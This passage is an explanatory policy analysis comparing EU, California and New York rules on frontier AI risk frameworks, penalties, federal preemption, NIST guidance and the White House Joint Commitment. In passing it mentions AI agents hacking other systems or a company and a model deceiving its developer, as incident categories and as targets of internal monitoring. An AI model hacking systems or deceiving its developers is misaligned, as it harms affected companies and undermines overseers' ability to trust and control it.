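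New York and California require frameworks that cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks as identical. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the topics, while a California one must describe how the developer "approaches" them. A single sentence about best practices would therefore be harder to defend in New York. The New York duty is still to describe, however, and a developer could describe a weak method in detail.

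New York differs more in how it supervises developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with their owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and share the office's costs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster notes that the earlier maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a disclosure statement is missing or remains false.

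The office can also make rules to implement the act, so it could define "industry consensus best practices" or list documents that developers must address. It probably could not require every developer to run an uplift study, because the act sets no standard for tests that such a rule would implement, and the additional requirements it specifically mentions concern reporting and publication.

In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the law requires an independent third-party assessment, a requirement that California and New York removed from their bills. The Center contrasts this with the EU, where manufacturers make their own declarations of conformity, but the contrast does not apply to signatories of the Code, which generally have to use independent external evaluators.

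### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and both appear to stand. President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked at the end of September, according to Duball. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The main litigation so far is over Colorado's AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*.

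Two proposals in Congress would have displaced state law:

- A bipartisan House draft from June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also have barred states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports.
- A Senate draft would have combined an override of state laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

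The House wording would probably cover the framework duties in both states, because those duties apply to companies that train frontier models. It is less clear whether the wording would cover SB 53's whistleblower protections, which resemble ordinary employment law. The Senate's duty of care would be closer to the Code than either state law is, because a court would have to decide how much care was enough, and accepted practice would be part of the evidence.

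The November midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, may revive these efforts. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Even if Congress displaced the state laws, a company with a covered model on the EU market would still need a Framework under the Code, or another way to show compliance with the AI Act.

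### Federal guidance without a federal law

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, publishes the best-known federal guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For measurement, it recommends starting with the most significant risks and documenting those the organisation cannot measure. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists later additions, including guidance on generative AI and guidelines from NIST's AI Safety Institute on preventing the misuse of advanced models. The government renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

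NIST's risk management framework has no legal force of its own, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act give it some indirectly. A developer can cite it as a national standard, and a developer that commits to NIST's recommendations in its own framework must then follow them. Developers still have a lot of freedom, because NIST's framework does not specify how many people an uplift study needs or what score makes a model too dangerous. A developer could follow it faithfully and still rely on an outdated question set.

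The government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to release it. Its criteria can hardly become part of an industry consensus while they remain secret.

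### The White House Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

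According to Duball, the controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and oversight staff must have enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. The terms on outside evaluation set only broad requirements. An independent committee of the board reviews internal reports on how the controls are working. Audits and board oversight could therefore catch a company that ignores its own controls, but an auditor without detailed criteria would find it harder to say that the controls themselves are too weak.

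The Commitment is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thinks it could lead to a self-regulation standard but leaves questions unanswered. Companies kept the White House's earlier voluntary AI commitments very unevenly. This is a reason to check that the audits take place before treating the promise as evidence of practice.

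State law could give the Commitment some indirect force. If a signatory includes the promised audits in its California framework, skipping them becomes a violation. A large developer that falsely claims to have been audited could also break SB 53's rule against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The signatures could help show an "industry consensus" on independent audits under both state laws, although Amazon and Microsoft did not sign and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker.

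### The three regimes compared

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term used | "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art" in the Code; "state of the art" in the AI Act | "Industry-consensus best practices" | "Industry consensus best practices" |
| Who defines it | The Code's glossary; the Act does not define its term | Nobody yet; a court would have to | Nobody yet; the new office could do so by rule |
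| Does it set a minimum? | Yes | No, but developers must keep to their own frameworks | No, but developers must describe their practices in detail and keep to their frameworks |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Maximum financial penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
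| Other measures | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None in SB 53 for framework violations | No operation in the state without a current disclosure statement |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU penalty is €600 million, and California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum. If penalties were the only consideration, a company would design its assessment for the EU and adapt it for the states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center similarly expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

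### Where one assessment file can serve all three

Providers can reuse much of their evidence across jurisdictions. A good uplift study on biological weapons is relevant in the EU, California and New York, as are the provider's capability thresholds, safeguard tests and reasons for choosing a method. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators around published safety frameworks, which makes a shared core document practical.

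The comparison group in Aldermoor's study, people with internet access but no model, also suits the two American state laws. Both exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same dangerous answers. However, the exclusion does not forbid marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax a safeguard when competitors do. Using such a clause in a published framework would not by itself break either law.

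Other parts of the file need separate versions or extra work:

- **Risks.** The EU file must cover harmful manipulation, which is not one of the American categories. It must also cover cyberattacks in which a person directs the model, whereas the American cyber category is limited to conduct without meaningful human oversight.
- **Publication.** Most of the EU file can stay confidential, but California and New York require a public framework and public summaries of each model's risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but have to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.
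- **Internal use.** Both states require summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, normally every three months. A file that starts with a model's release would miss this.
- **Incidents.** An AI agent that hacks a company without injuring anyone may have to be reported in the EU within five days. It would probably not be a "critical safety incident" in either state, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

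If Aldermoor writes one public framework for all three places and promises in it to use evaluations that are "at least state of the art", California's Attorney General could sue it for using an outdated test. A Californian court might then have to interpret the Code's term before any European court does. Aldermoor could avoid this by publishing a vaguer framework in the United States and giving the AI Office a stricter one, but it would have to make sure that the public version did not mislead readers about its practices.
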